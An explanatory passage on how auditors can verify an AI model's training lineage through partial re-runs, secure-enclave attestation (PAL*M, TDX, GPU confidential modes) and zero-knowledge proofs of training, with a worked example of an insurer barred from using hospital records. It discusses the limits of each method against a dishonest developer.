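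The procedure protects the insurer as well as the hospital. An auditor can't fail P by reporting a false mismatch, because the referee would find the error. But the referee can only decide whether someone followed the declared instructions, not whether D labelled the claims.

### Repeating all of P's run

Sampling is a compromise for runs that are too expensive to repeat in full, but P's run is small enough to repeat. P trained on 327,680,000 tokens, so the auditor could rent a machine that trains on 5,000 tokens a second and repeat all 100 segments in about 18 hours. Olmo 3's base model trained on nearly 17,000 times as many tokens in its first stage alone.

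If the insurer used repeatable settings, the auditor can start from B, train on C with the declared code, and compare the hash of the result with the hash of P. A match is strong evidence because it shows that B, C and the code are enough to produce P exactly. If the auditor does this on a machine with no network connection, the code can't fetch anything else, so the files on that machine are the only inputs. Replacing even one claim with a hospital record would almost certainly change the hash. The auditor still has to read the code, in case it contains a copy of the finished weights.

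This gives the hospital the completeness that a signed manifest lacks, without requiring the auditor to see H. However, it covers only the last stage of the lineage, not how B or C was made. The insurer could also have tried many seeds and kept the one whose model agreed best with D. Deriving the seed from the data and logging every plan would limit this.

If the insurer didn't use repeatable settings, the final hashes will differ even if it was honest. The auditor can then compare segment by segment with a tolerance, though this might miss a few hospital records. Retraining is a better option for a model that takes so little compute to train. The auditor runs the declared code on B and C, and the insurer deploys the new copy instead of P, so nobody has to establish what happened during the original run.

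Choi and colleagues point out that a government repeating every training run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. For a large base model such as B, the auditor has to rely on memorisation tests for every segment and re-runs for a few. The auditor also needs suitable hardware, since a developer may have used thousands of specialised chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together until the training between two checkpoints is short enough for the auditor to re-run.

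### Reinforcement learning

The seed scheme does not apply to reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training for advanced models. The model generates its own training examples during the run, so they don't exist when the developer has to compute the seed. Choi and colleagues left this problem to future work.

An auditor can still replay a record of the training run. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a system for small reinforcement learning runs in two simulated environments. The system logs every action and every change to the model in a chain of hashes. To verify the log, it repeats each recorded action in the environment and compares the outcome and reward with the recorded ones. The paper states that this does not certify the original training process or show that the logging program recorded the process faithfully.

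For language models, the auditor also has to replay the scoring of answers. Suppose the insurer gave P a final round of reinforcement learning and used D to score P's risk assessments. If the auditor replayed only the weight updates, using the recorded answers and scores, everything would match without exposing D's role. The auditor should therefore also demand the scoring model's weights and recompute the scores. The insurer would then have to reveal D or be unable to explain the scores.

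### What the insurer has to disclose

Re-running parts of the training requires the training data, weights and code, which companies most want to protect. P's training data consists of customers' insurance claims, and privacy law may restrict who can see them.

If the auditor re-runs only a sample, the insurer can withhold most of the data until the auditor has chosen the segments. It commits to the hashes first, then hands over only the examples those segments used. The share of claims disclosed is still larger than the share of segments re-run, because P's run passed over C twice in different orders. An auditor who re-runs ten of the 50 segments in each pass sees 20% of the claims from each. By the formula in Jia and colleagues, that comes to 36% of all the claims, or 360,000 out of a million.

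Liu and Sharma designed a step-by-step record that doesn't require the developer to hand over the data, because the sampled steps are repeated on the developer's own machines. Keeping the record used at most 11% more memory in their tests, but the auditor has to trust the program that signs it. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for both disclosure and that trust, but they require much more computation.

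A third option is a sealed cluster, a group of computers that both parties trust and that has no outside connection. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could give the auditor only hashes in advance and load the files onto the cluster for the test. For P, one machine in a locked room might be enough. The insurer's staff load B, C and the code, the auditor checks the hashes and starts the run, and only the hash of the result leaves the room. Afterwards the staff and the auditor wipe the disks together. The auditor may still need to read the code and a sample of the claims, but can do so in the same room without keeping a copy.

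Clusters for larger models would have to satisfy parties with much less reason to trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, considers how rival states could check each other's AI development. It proposes small clusters that both sides help to secure, where inspectors could repeat parts of a declared training run. The paper lists these clusters among the things that still have to be built, along with tests for code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial re-run.

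## Attestation by secure hardware

Re-running P's training in a locked room gives the auditor strong evidence, but somebody has to prepare the room, load the data and wait for the run to finish. A secure enclave could supply much of the same evidence while the insurer trains P for the first time. An enclave is an area of a computer that the chip isolates from all other software, including the owner's, and the chip can sign a report of what ran there. The auditor can check this report months later without seeing any insurance claims. However, the evidence is only as trustworthy as the chip, which the insurer may own.

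### How an enclave identifies its software

Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protect one program. Newer ones, called confidential virtual machines, protect a whole operating system and everything running on it, so developers can keep their usual training software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) lists versions from Intel, AMD, Arm and Hygon. The host, meaning the rest of the computer, starts the virtual machine and supplies its disk and network, but the processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys the host never has.

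Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe the steps for Intel's version, TDX:

1. The host loads an image that contains the operating system and the training program. A trusted Intel component, the TDX module, hashes the image as it creates the virtual machine. This hash is the measurement.
2. The training program runs. It hashes its inputs and outputs and hands these hashes to the TDX module, together with a challenge, a value that ties the report to one request.
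3. The processor puts the measurement and the hashes into a report and adds an authentication code, which it computes with a secret key.
4. The host carries the report to a second Intel component, the quoting enclave, which checks the code and then signs the report. If the host altered the report on the way, the check fails.
5. The auditor verifies the signature using Intel's certificates.

The insurer controls the host, so it could load an image whose training program misreports the data it used. That image would have a different measurement from the correct one. To know which measurement to expect, the auditor has to read the code, build the image from it and compute the hash themselves.

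### Adding the GPU to the report

Language models train on GPUs, which need their own protection, and NVIDIA's H100 and B200 have a confidential mode that provides it. Each chip holds a secret fixed in its hardware. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) to derive the key that signs its reports. A certificate identifies the chip as a genuine NVIDIA product. The processor's enclave and the GPU agree on session keys so that the host can't read or change what passes between them.

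A GPU report isn't enough on its own, because the processor's enclave controls what work and data the GPU receives. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA for checking, and returns one signed result for up to eight GPUs. Larger clusters also have switches and network cards between the GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers attestation for several of these.

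Here is a simplified result for P, with the same shortened hashes as the manifest:

```
1  Software     image 3d9a
2  Challenge    71f0
3  Operation    fine-tuning
4  Inputs       B a904, C 5be2, settings c318
5  Output       P 7c1e
6  Processor    Intel TDX, current firmware
7  GPU          H100, driver and firmware match, debugging off
8  Signatures   valid, no certificate revoked
```

The auditor compares line 1 with the image built from the code they read, and lines 4 and 5 with the manifest. The challenge in line 2 stops the insurer from passing off an old report as a new one. Normally the auditor would choose a random number as the challenge, but no auditor is present when the insurer trains P, so Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving it from a timestamp.

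NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the separate results behind line 7, including whether the GPU's measurements match the reference values for its driver and firmware, and whether its debugging functions are off. The wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, describes a public NVIDIA service from which anyone can download the reference values. Versions matter because enclaves have bugs. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw that could have let a host's administrator interfere with enclaves on some AMD processors. An update fixes the flaw, so an auditor should reject a report from a machine that lacks the update.

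### Data that doesn't fit in protected memory

PAL\*M is a system for attesting how developers train and use large generative models. A team mostly at the University of Waterloo in Canada published it in January 2026, in a paper of the same name. Three members of the team had earlier built Laminator, which ran the training of small classifiers inside an SGX enclave and signed hashes of the data, the model and the training process. Laminator used only the CPU and kept the whole computation inside one enclave, but a large language model needs GPUs, and its training data may be far too big for an enclave's memory.

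When the data fits in the enclave, PAL\*M loads all of it, hashes it once and trains on that copy, which the host can't access. C would fit easily, since it takes up about 660 megabytes at four bytes per token and the test machine's enclave had 128 gigabytes. The 5.5 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's first training stage would take up 22 terabytes, so they would have to stay on a disk outside the enclave.

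Whoever controls the disk could give the enclave one dataset to hash and swap in another for training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. But training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash gives a different result for every order.

An incremental multiset hash gives the same result for any order. It turns each record into a large number, multiplies the numbers together, and keeps only the remainder after division by a prime *q*:

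```
MSH(M) = product of h(b)^(number of times b occurs in M), modulo q
```

Here M is the collection of records and h(b) is the number for record b. Take three records whose numbers are 5, 12 and 30, and let *q* be 101:

```
Order 1, 2, 3:    5 × 12 =    60
                 60 × 30 = 1,800    remainder 83

Order 3, 1, 2:   30 ×  5 =   150    remainder 49
                 49 × 12 =   588    remainder 83
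```

If the insurer swaps the third record for a hospital record whose number is 31, the result is 42. The enclave needs to store only the running product, however long the dataset is. With a prime as small as 101, anyone could find other records that also give 83. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, and nobody knows a practical way to find matching records for a prime that large.

PAL\*M also attaches to each record the position that the program requested. If the program requests record 2 and the disk returns record 3, the enclave hashes record 3's text with the number 2, and the final product is wrong. Without the positions, the insurer could feed the claims to the program in any order it chose, which can change how the model behaves.

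The method assumes that the program reads every record exactly once. For a model like P, which makes two passes over its data, the enclave could compute a separate product for each pass. The product is also a different kind of value from the hash-tree root that a developer commits to before training. PAL\*M can read the dataset inside the enclave, compute both values and attest that they came from the same data. Linking a multiset hash to an ordinary hash in this way took under six minutes for about 740,000 records.

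### What PAL\*M attests and what it costs

PAL\*M can attest that a program cleaned a dataset, that given statistics describe the dataset, or that training on it produced a given model. Its other reports cover fine-tuning, quantization (storing weights with fewer digits to save memory), test scores, single answers and whole chat sessions. Each report contains hashes of all inputs and outputs. A fine-tuning report, for example, contains hashes of the starting model, the dataset, the settings, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the finished model.

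The auditor learns from such a report that P came from a file with C's hash, but not what the file contains. Developers can add their own programs to PAL\*M, and a short one could help the hospital by counting the records that appear in both H and C. The hospital and the insurer would each load their records into one enclave, and neither would see the other's data. The count would miss paraphrases and risk scores that D had added.

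Chantasantitam and colleagues built a prototype with one Intel server processor and one H100. The table gives the share of total running time that PAL\*M itself took up:

| Operation | Data in memory | Data on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing statistics on a dataset | 0.02% | 42.5% |
| Cleaning a dataset | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning models of 4 to 8 billion weights | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
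| Testing them on multiple-choice questions | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |

Quantizing an eight-billion-weight model, which involves no dataset, had an overhead of 4.8%. The overhead was 3.8% to 11.4% for chat sessions of 50 prompts and 46% to 66% for single prompts. The paper's summary gives a figure of under 11% for common operations, but one of the tests and one of the chat sessions very slightly exceeded that.

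The figures vary so much because hashing a record from disk takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the program does with it next. That hardly mattered when fine-tuning the largest model, which took 311 milliseconds per record, but it mattered much more for cleaning, which took four milliseconds. A developer has to clean a dataset only once, however, and a different multiset hash, based on elliptic curves, cut the hashing overhead by 47% in one test.

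The team also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. The modelled attacker controls the network, the disk and the host. Tamarin proved, among other things, that the auditor accepts a report only if the quoting enclave signed it, and that the output in an accepted report came from the stated operation and inputs. The team proved one step about multiset hashes by hand. The proofs assume the chips are trustworthy and cover only the design, so a bug in the prototype's Python code could still break these guarantees.

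PAL\*M goes further than Atlas, Intel's record-keeping framework. Atlas doesn't attest the GPU, and it hashes whole files, which leaves time for someone to alter a file between hashing and use. But PAL\*M's prototype has a single GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, including how to handle a machine that can't be trusted.

### The price of running inside an enclave

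All of PAL\*M's figures come on top of the enclave's own cost, because the team compared runs inside an enclave with and without PAL\*M. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the enclave's cost. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and ran the same jobs on the same machine with protection on and off:

| | One B200 GPU | Several B200 GPUs in one machine |
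|---|---|---|
| Running a model | Under 1% less output with patched software, 34–39% less without | 1.5% less on four GPUs, about 3% on eight, up to 15% for short answers |
| Training a model | Not tested | Steps take 11–13% longer on eight GPUs, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers |

Calculations run at nearly full speed, but moving encrypted data between chips causes delays. With unpatched software, a single GPU sat idle after each token while an encrypted copy went to the CPU. The patches let it start on the next token during the transfer. In the eight-GPU training runs, the GPUs split the work of each step and constantly exchanged intermediate results, and software can't remove the delay from encrypting that traffic. Training on one GPU has no such traffic, so encryption should slow it less than training on eight.

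*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an older study, reports a larger slowdown. On a single H100, a server handled 45% to 70% more requests with protection off. The server kept swapping three models in and out of the GPU's memory, and every swap required encrypting and decrypting a whole model. An insurer that kept P loaded would avoid most of this slowdown.

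Slower training is therefore a weak excuse for an insurer to refuse to train P in an enclave. Even a 24% slowdown would add only about four hours to an 18-hour run. None of these studies measured training across many machines, which is how companies make large base models. Asad and Grunseid note that confidential mode blocks the fast direct connection between GPUs in different machines, so the slowdown there could be much larger.

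Many GPUs, including the A100 and the RTX 4090, have no confidential mode. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) used an enclave on the CPU to supervise such GPUs. They wanted to prove that a developer had added the random noise that keeps a model from revealing individual records. The GPU does the heavy calculation, and the enclave adds the noise, updates the weights and repeats a random sample of the GPU's work. On language tasks, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary training of the same kind, while training entirely inside the CPU's enclave took eight to nine times as long.

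Ge and colleagues accept that their checks may miss a GPU that cheats in fewer than 50 steps, under 1% of the run. In their experiments, cheating this little gained the developer almost nothing. That reasoning doesn't apply to the hospital's rule, because P breaks it if even one step used a hospital record.

### Chaining the reports from C and B to P

One report covers one operation. To cover P's history, the auditor lines up several, so that the output hash of each appears among the inputs of the next:

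```
Report 1   cleaning       export 11d7             → C 5be2
Report 2   fine-tuning    B a904 + C 5be2         → P 7c1e
Report 3   quantization   P 7c1e                  → Q d45b
Report 4   answering      Q d45b + application    → risk assessment
```

Q is the compressed copy of P that the insurer runs for customers. If any of these reports is missing, the others are still true but no longer support the hospital's claim. Without report 1, C could be C′, the file with D's risk scores. Without report 2, P could have started from D. Without report 3, nothing connects Q, which sets the prices, to P, which has the clean history.

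The four reports also don't attest how B's publisher trained it or how the claims system produced the export. The first gap is harmless only if B is older than H. The second matters because if the export already contained D's scores, all four reports would be in order even though the insurer's model breaks the rule.

Training inside the enclave gives much better evidence than a signed manifest that the list of inputs is complete. The insurer writes the manifest's list itself, while the enclave hashes what the program actually loads. The auditor has to confirm from the code that the program hashes everything it reads and can't fetch anything over the network. If so, the insurer can't add hospital records to the run without changing a hash.

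The report doesn't cover computation outside the enclave. The insurer could train P in the enclave, then train another model on an ordinary server and use that one to price policies. Report 4 is meant to prevent this, but only for answers that come with a report. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* adds that a user needs proof that their connection ends in the attested machine. Otherwise the insurer could keep an enclave running for the auditor and send customers' applications somewhere else. The rule could require a report for every price, but attesting one answer at a time is slow, so the insurer would do better to process applications in sessions of 50 or more.

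### When the insurer owns the machine

Chipmakers designed confidential computing mainly to hide cloud customers' data from the cloud company's staff and software. In an audit, the party with a motive to cheat may own the server and the building that houses it, which would let them physically tamper with the hardware.

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could forge attestations from current Intel and AMD processors and defeat those of attached NVIDIA GPUs, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. An insurer able to do this could train P on any data and produce a validly signed report naming only B and C. The proofs for PAL\*M wouldn't prevent this, because they assume the signing keys are safe, and Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude physical attacks.

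The manufacturers also exclude physical attacks of this type. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel repeated that such attacks are outside what its technology protects against. AMD gave the same answer in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said that it didn't plan a fix. AMD has sometimes done more than its policy requires. In December 2025, it released updates for another problem that also needed physical access, and *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes them as an extra layer of defence.

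This is a reasonable position for a company selling to cloud customers, who can often rely on guards and locked doors. The hospital should therefore treat a report from the insurer's own server as weaker evidence than the same report from a cloud company with no stake in the result. The contract could require the insurer to train P at such a company, from a list the hospital approves, and require the company to confirm that the server named in the report is in its data centre. The insurer would then need an accomplice to gain physical access to the hardware.

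Repeating P's run would also confirm the report without relying on the insurer's chip. If a base model's training run is too large to repeat in full, re-running even a few randomly chosen parts would make forging the report riskier.

### Hardware that resists its owner

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for the British research agency ARIA, proposes a design meant to keep AI chips secure even against their owners. A "guarantee processor" would monitor what an AI chip does and check it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip from tampering. The design would be open for anyone to inspect, because its intended users include rival governments, which would not trust a secret one.

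For checks on past training, Petrie and Aarne think it's enough for the enclosure to show signs of tampering that an inspector can find later. Enforcing a promise about future use takes more, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the enclosure open. The enclosure would then have to disable the chip permanently before the owner got control. The hospital mostly needs checks on past training, so its auditor could visit once a year, examine the enclosures and reject every report from a damaged one.

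Building the guarantee processor into the AI chip would give the best security, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to have a meaningful effect. Manufacturers would need one to four years to change their designs, and older chips would stay useful for advanced AI for roughly another three or four years. Adding parts to existing chips would be quicker, but owners might be able to separate those parts from the chip more easily. As a compromise, Petrie and Aarne prefer modifying the network card, which third parties might be able to do without the chipmaker's help. The guarantee processor would then directly monitor data entering and leaving the chip, so it wouldn't have to rely on the chip's reports of its own work.

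They hoped to have such hardware ready for large data centres by 2027 and suggested that developers might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2%. Their plan relies on advanced AI needing many specialised chips from very few suppliers, which makes it realistic to control nearly all the chips. The insurer's case is different because D can label every claim in C in an afternoon on one rented machine, which could be an old one with no enclosure.

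## Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The insurer could prove how it trained P without showing anyone its insurance claims or the model's weights, and the hospital could check the proof itself, even years later. The auditor has to trust the chip when relying on an enclave's report, but a zero-knowledge proof removes that need. The main obstacle is the computing power required to produce the proof.

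### What a proof of training establishes

The insurer first publishes commitments to C and to P's weights. It then proves that the declared training algorithm, run on the committed dataset, produces the committed weights. For a fine-tuned model like P, the statement must also fix the starting weights. VFT, the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, uses three public values: a hash of the starting model, a commitment to the dataset, and a description of the training program. The proof should fail if the developer trained on a record outside the dataset, skipped a step or changed the learning rate.

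If the proof is sound, model P's weights were computed only from B and dataset C, so hospital records outside C could not have been used. An auditor can also confirm this by repeating the whole training run, but then needs access to the data and the weights.

ZkAudit has a second stage after the proof of training. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the auditor can then choose any function to run on the committed data and weights, and the developer proves the result without proving the training again.

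### Turning a training step into equations

Take a model with a single weight, w, that predicts p = w × x. The weight starts at 3, the training example has x = 2 and a correct answer of y = 10, and the learning rate is 1/8. One step of training to reduce the squared error looks like this:

```
Prediction    p   = w × x          6 = 3 × 2
Error         e   = p − y         −4 = 6 − 10
Gradient      g   = 2 × e × x    −16 = 2 × (−4) × 2
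New weight    8w′ = 8w − g        40 = 24 + 16,  so w′ = 5
```

The insurer commits to every number on the right and proves that the numbers satisfy the four equations. The last equation has a factor of 8 because proof systems use whole numbers. These systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With the prime 101, for example, −16 would become 85.

A real training step has far too many multiplications to check one by one. Most of them belong to matrix products, in which each entry is a sum of products, and a method called sumcheck can verify a long sum in a few short rounds. Here is one round for a sum of four products:

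```
Claim       (1, 2, 3, 4) · (2, 1, 0, 3) = 16
Insurer     sends g(X) = 4 + 8X
Auditor     checks g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 12 = 16
Auditor     picks X = 5, so the next claim is g(5) = 44
Next claim  (11, 12) · (−8, 11) = 44
```

The auditor sees only g and the claimed sums, never the lists. To get the shorter lists, the insurer splits each list in half and computes first half + X × (second half − first half). With X = 5, the first list becomes 1 + 5 × 2 = 11 and 2 + 5 × 2 = 12. The formula g(X) gives the sum of products for any X the auditor might later pick.

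If the insurer claimed 17 instead of 16, it would have to send a false g. A false g can match the true one at no more than two values of X, and the auditor picks from about 2^255 values. Each round halves the lists, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds to reduce each list to one value. The insurer then reveals both values, and the auditor checks that their product equals the last claim and that they match the commitments. In practice, software usually derives X from a hash of the earlier messages, so the auditor doesn't have to be online.

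### Why training is harder to prove than running a model

A model makes its predictions in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works from the error back through every layer to find how each weight should change. LoRA leaves the weights of B unchanged, but the backward pass still has to go through B's layers to reach the thin matrices. The insurer has to account for every intermediate value in both passes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one LoRA step on a model with seven billion weights. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

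Some functions are not sums or products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. The usual way to prove such functions were computed correctly is to publish a table of inputs and correct outputs, then prove that every pair the model used appears in it. One table for all possible inputs would be enormous, so *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each input into five digits and looks up each digit in a table of 65,536 entries. This works because an exponential can be split into one factor per digit, as in e^352 = e^300 × e^50 × e^2. The backward pass needs further proofs for the slopes of these functions.

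The rule for updating the weights adds another non-linear step. VFT proves updates made with AdamW, a common rule that keeps two running averages, m and v, for each trainable weight. Leaving out a correction that matters mostly in the first steps, the equations are:

```
m′ = 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v′ = 0.95 v + 0.05 g²
w′ = w − η × m′ / (√v′ + ε) − η × λ × w
```

Here g is the gradient, η the learning rate, ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ a constant that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The square root and the division require another table.

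Many proof systems also use numbers of about 256 bits, which AI chips handle poorly because they are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLoRA's code on a seven-billion-weight model, proving a training step took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself.

Proofs also need fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, whereas developers normally train with floating-point numbers. If the insurer has already trained P with floating-point numbers, the proof's equations won't reproduce P's weights exactly. The insurer would have to train again in the proof's number format and deploy the new model. Training this way seems to reduce quality only slightly. With LoRA matrices 8 wide, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 2.2% higher for VFT's models than for models with ordinary fine-tuning.

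### The cost of 10,000 steps

Garg and colleagues designed the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues re-ran that protocol on their own hardware for a model with about 1,000 weights. The commitment took 3,690 seconds and the proof another 600.

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) present Kaizen, a proof system that handles neural networks. They tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with ten million weights, using 16 images per iteration. Their first version took 22 minutes to prove each iteration, and a later one about 15. Kaizen merges the proof of each iteration with the proof of all earlier ones, so the final proof stays the same size however long the training run is. In the first version, the final proof was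 1.36 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to check.

Merging saves the auditor work, but the developer must still prove every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the work of proving a complete training process grows in proportion to the number of iterations. Multiplying the published times by P's 10,000 steps gives:

| System | Model | One step | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
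| ZkAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | 328 seconds | 38 days |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, 10 million weights | About 15 minutes | 104 days |
| zkLoRA (August 2025) | Six language models, 3 to 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds | 14–29 days |
| VFT (October 2025) | Unnamed language model, LoRA 8 wide | 16.8 seconds | 47 hours |

None of these figures is a forecast for P. Kaizen's and ZkAudit's models are hundreds of times smaller than a typical language model, and their steps process a few images. Liao and colleagues used one training example per step, whereas P uses 32, and ran their measurements on one A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They list the time to commit to intermediate values, 156 to 554 seconds, separately. These values change at every step, so the true time per step may be two or three times as long.

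The 47-hour figure needs the most caution. P's LoRA matrices are 16 wide, and at that width VFT took 31.2 seconds per step, or 87 hours for 10,000 steps. More importantly, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* doesn't name the base model or give its size, so nobody can scale its timings to another model. The paper also describes one pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64, or 3,125 steps, but reports results for passes of 10,000 steps.

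VFT's speed is also hard to reconcile with other measurements. If each step covers 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, VFT needs about a quarter of a second per sequence. Xia and colleagues measured 253 seconds for a sequence of that length with zkLoRA's code. VFT used two to four GPUs instead of one, and its model may be much smaller, but the two speeds differ by a factor of nearly 1,000. An auditor shouldn't plan around the 47-hour figure until someone repeats the experiment on a named model.

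Measurements by Xia and colleagues allow a rough estimate for P. Suppose B has seven billion weights. P's run processed 320,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, counting both passes over C. On one A100, the proof took 76 seconds for a sequence of 512 tokens and 253 seconds for one of 2,048. At those rates, proving P's run would take between about 280 and 940 days.

Proving all 32 sequences of a step together might save time, because showing that the computation used B's committed weights takes about 11.5 seconds however long the sequence is. The insurer could also prove different steps on different machines, and 100 GPUs would finish in roughly three to nine days. However, zkLoRA adapts only one type of matrix in each layer, and P may adapt several, which could make the proof take longer.

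zkLoRA also produces separate proofs for each step instead of merging them. Liao and colleagues report a checking time of 2.23 seconds for the seven-billion-weight Llama 2. If each of P's sequences needed its own proof, the auditor would spend more than eight days checking them, compared with about 18 hours to repeat the run. Merging is therefore essential. VFT reports that merging 10,000 step proofs took under nine minutes on four GPUs, and that the final proof took 0.18 seconds to check.

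For a run as small as P's, repeating the training in a locked room is much cheaper than proving it. A proof makes more sense if the law forbids anyone outside the insurer from seeing the claims, or if many parties want to check the result and don't trust one another's auditors. A cheaper compromise, which Xia and colleagues list as an open problem, is to commit to the intermediate states during training and prove only a random sample of steps. Like re-running random segments, this would probably miss a few hospital records used in one step.

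### Proving a result instead of the training

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of the backward pass by proving something else. Despite its name, which stands for zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, zkLLMPoT does not prove how anyone trained a model. It proves how well a finished checkpoint predicts certain texts:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss, and a range of acceptable values.
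2. The developer commits to the checkpoint's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and reveals them.
4. The developer runs the committed model on the texts and proves the resulting loss.

The developer has to commit before seeing the texts, because otherwise it could train the model on them. The compute needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run, since the proof covers only a forward pass.

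For texts of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. Committing to the smaller models took another 138 to 206 seconds, but a developer can reuse that commitment in later audits. Softmax took up 56% to 64% of the proving time on the smaller models.

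These times cover the main operations of a language model. Liang and colleagues timed the operations separately on one A100 with 40 GB of memory, using made-up numbers as inputs, and added up the results. They estimated some times for other model sizes from measured trends. A complete proof for a real model could therefore take longer.

Even a complete proof would not establish P's lineage. Suppose the auditor sends P some insurance claims and the insurer proves that P's loss on them is 1.9. A model trained from B on C could have that loss, but so could one that started from D or was trained on D's labels. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a proof as a guarantee of provenance.

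The method could still help when the insurer won't release P's weights. If the auditor chose a record from H as the test text, an unusually low loss would be a reason to investigate. Membership inference of this kind has weaknesses, but the proof would guarantee that the loss came from the committed model.

### Proving that a record is absent

A proof of training connects P to C, but the hospital also needs to know that C contains no record from H. A hash tree can show this if its leaves are in ascending order, as in the earlier example. A full check has four steps:

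1. The insurer hashes every record in C, sorts the hashes, builds a tree and publishes its root.
2. It proves that the whole list is in ascending order, and that the tree contains the same records as the dataset in the proof of training.
3. The auditor sends it the hash of a record from H.
4. The insurer reveals the hashes on either side of that value and shows that they occupy consecutive places in the tree.

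Without the second step, the insurer could put a hospital record with the hash 50 at the end of the list and still show that 42 and 63 are neighbours. It could also train on one dataset and answer questions about a cleaner one.

The proofs are small. If C has about a million records, each proof needs two paths of 20 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. If H had 50,000 records, proving that all of them are absent from C would take about 64 megabytes.

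Keeping the records secret is harder. The hospital and the insurer must get the same hash for the same record, so the insurer can't use the normal method of stopping outsiders from guessing a record's contents, which is to add a secret random number to the record before hashing it. Someone who sees the neighbouring hashes could then test guesses about the insurer's customers. To prevent this, the insurer can prove in zero knowledge that suitable neighbours exist without revealing them. Alternatively, in ZkAudit's second stage, the auditor's function could count the records that appear in both C and a committed list from the hospital, and the insurer would prove that the count is zero.

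All these methods find only exact copies. Here is a hospital record beside a version that the insurer might have put in C:

```
H:  Patient 4471. Type 2 diabetes. HbA1c 8.1%.
C:  patient 4471 has type-2 diabetes, last HbA1c 8.1 %
```

A person can see that two records describe the same patient even when their hashes have nothing in common. An insurer that trained on the second record could therefore truthfully prove that the first is absent from its training data. Storing the original text in a different file encoding can have the same effect.

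The parties could agree to remove punctuation and capitalization before hashing, or hash only the patient number, test date and result. This would catch many simple edits, but it would also flag test results that customers had lawfully sent to the insurer themselves, so the auditor would have to investigate each match. No choice of fields would catch the risk scores in C′, because D's scores contain no text from H.

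### Outside the proof

VFT can also prove that a dataset meets quotas. Each record has a tag for its source and subject, and in one simulated case the rule allowed at most 5% of the records in each pass to have a medical tag. A quota of zero for records tagged as coming from H would not be enough to enforce the hospital's rule, because the developer writes the tags before committing to the dataset. If the insurer tagged a hospital record as an insurance claim, the quota proof would still pass.

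Rounding creates a smaller gap because VFT accepts any new weights within a set tolerance of the exact result. The insurer could choose its preferred values within that range at each of 10,000 steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* answers that the limit applies at every step, but small differences can still add up. An auditor should ask for exact fixed-point results, or for evidence that the accumulated differences can't matter.

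The software that checks the proofs can also have bugs. Xia and colleagues modified the code of zkLLM, a system for proving that someone ran a language model correctly, and found that it did not connect the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights. Before relying on such software, the auditor should test that it rejects false weights and false data.

A proof of training also can't show which model the insurer uses to set prices, but a separate proof for each answer could. Xia and colleagues cite a time of just under 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-weight model processed 2,048 tokens. They also cite a company's much faster figure of 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights. Such proofs could connect every price to the committed P if the insurer had to attach one to each price.

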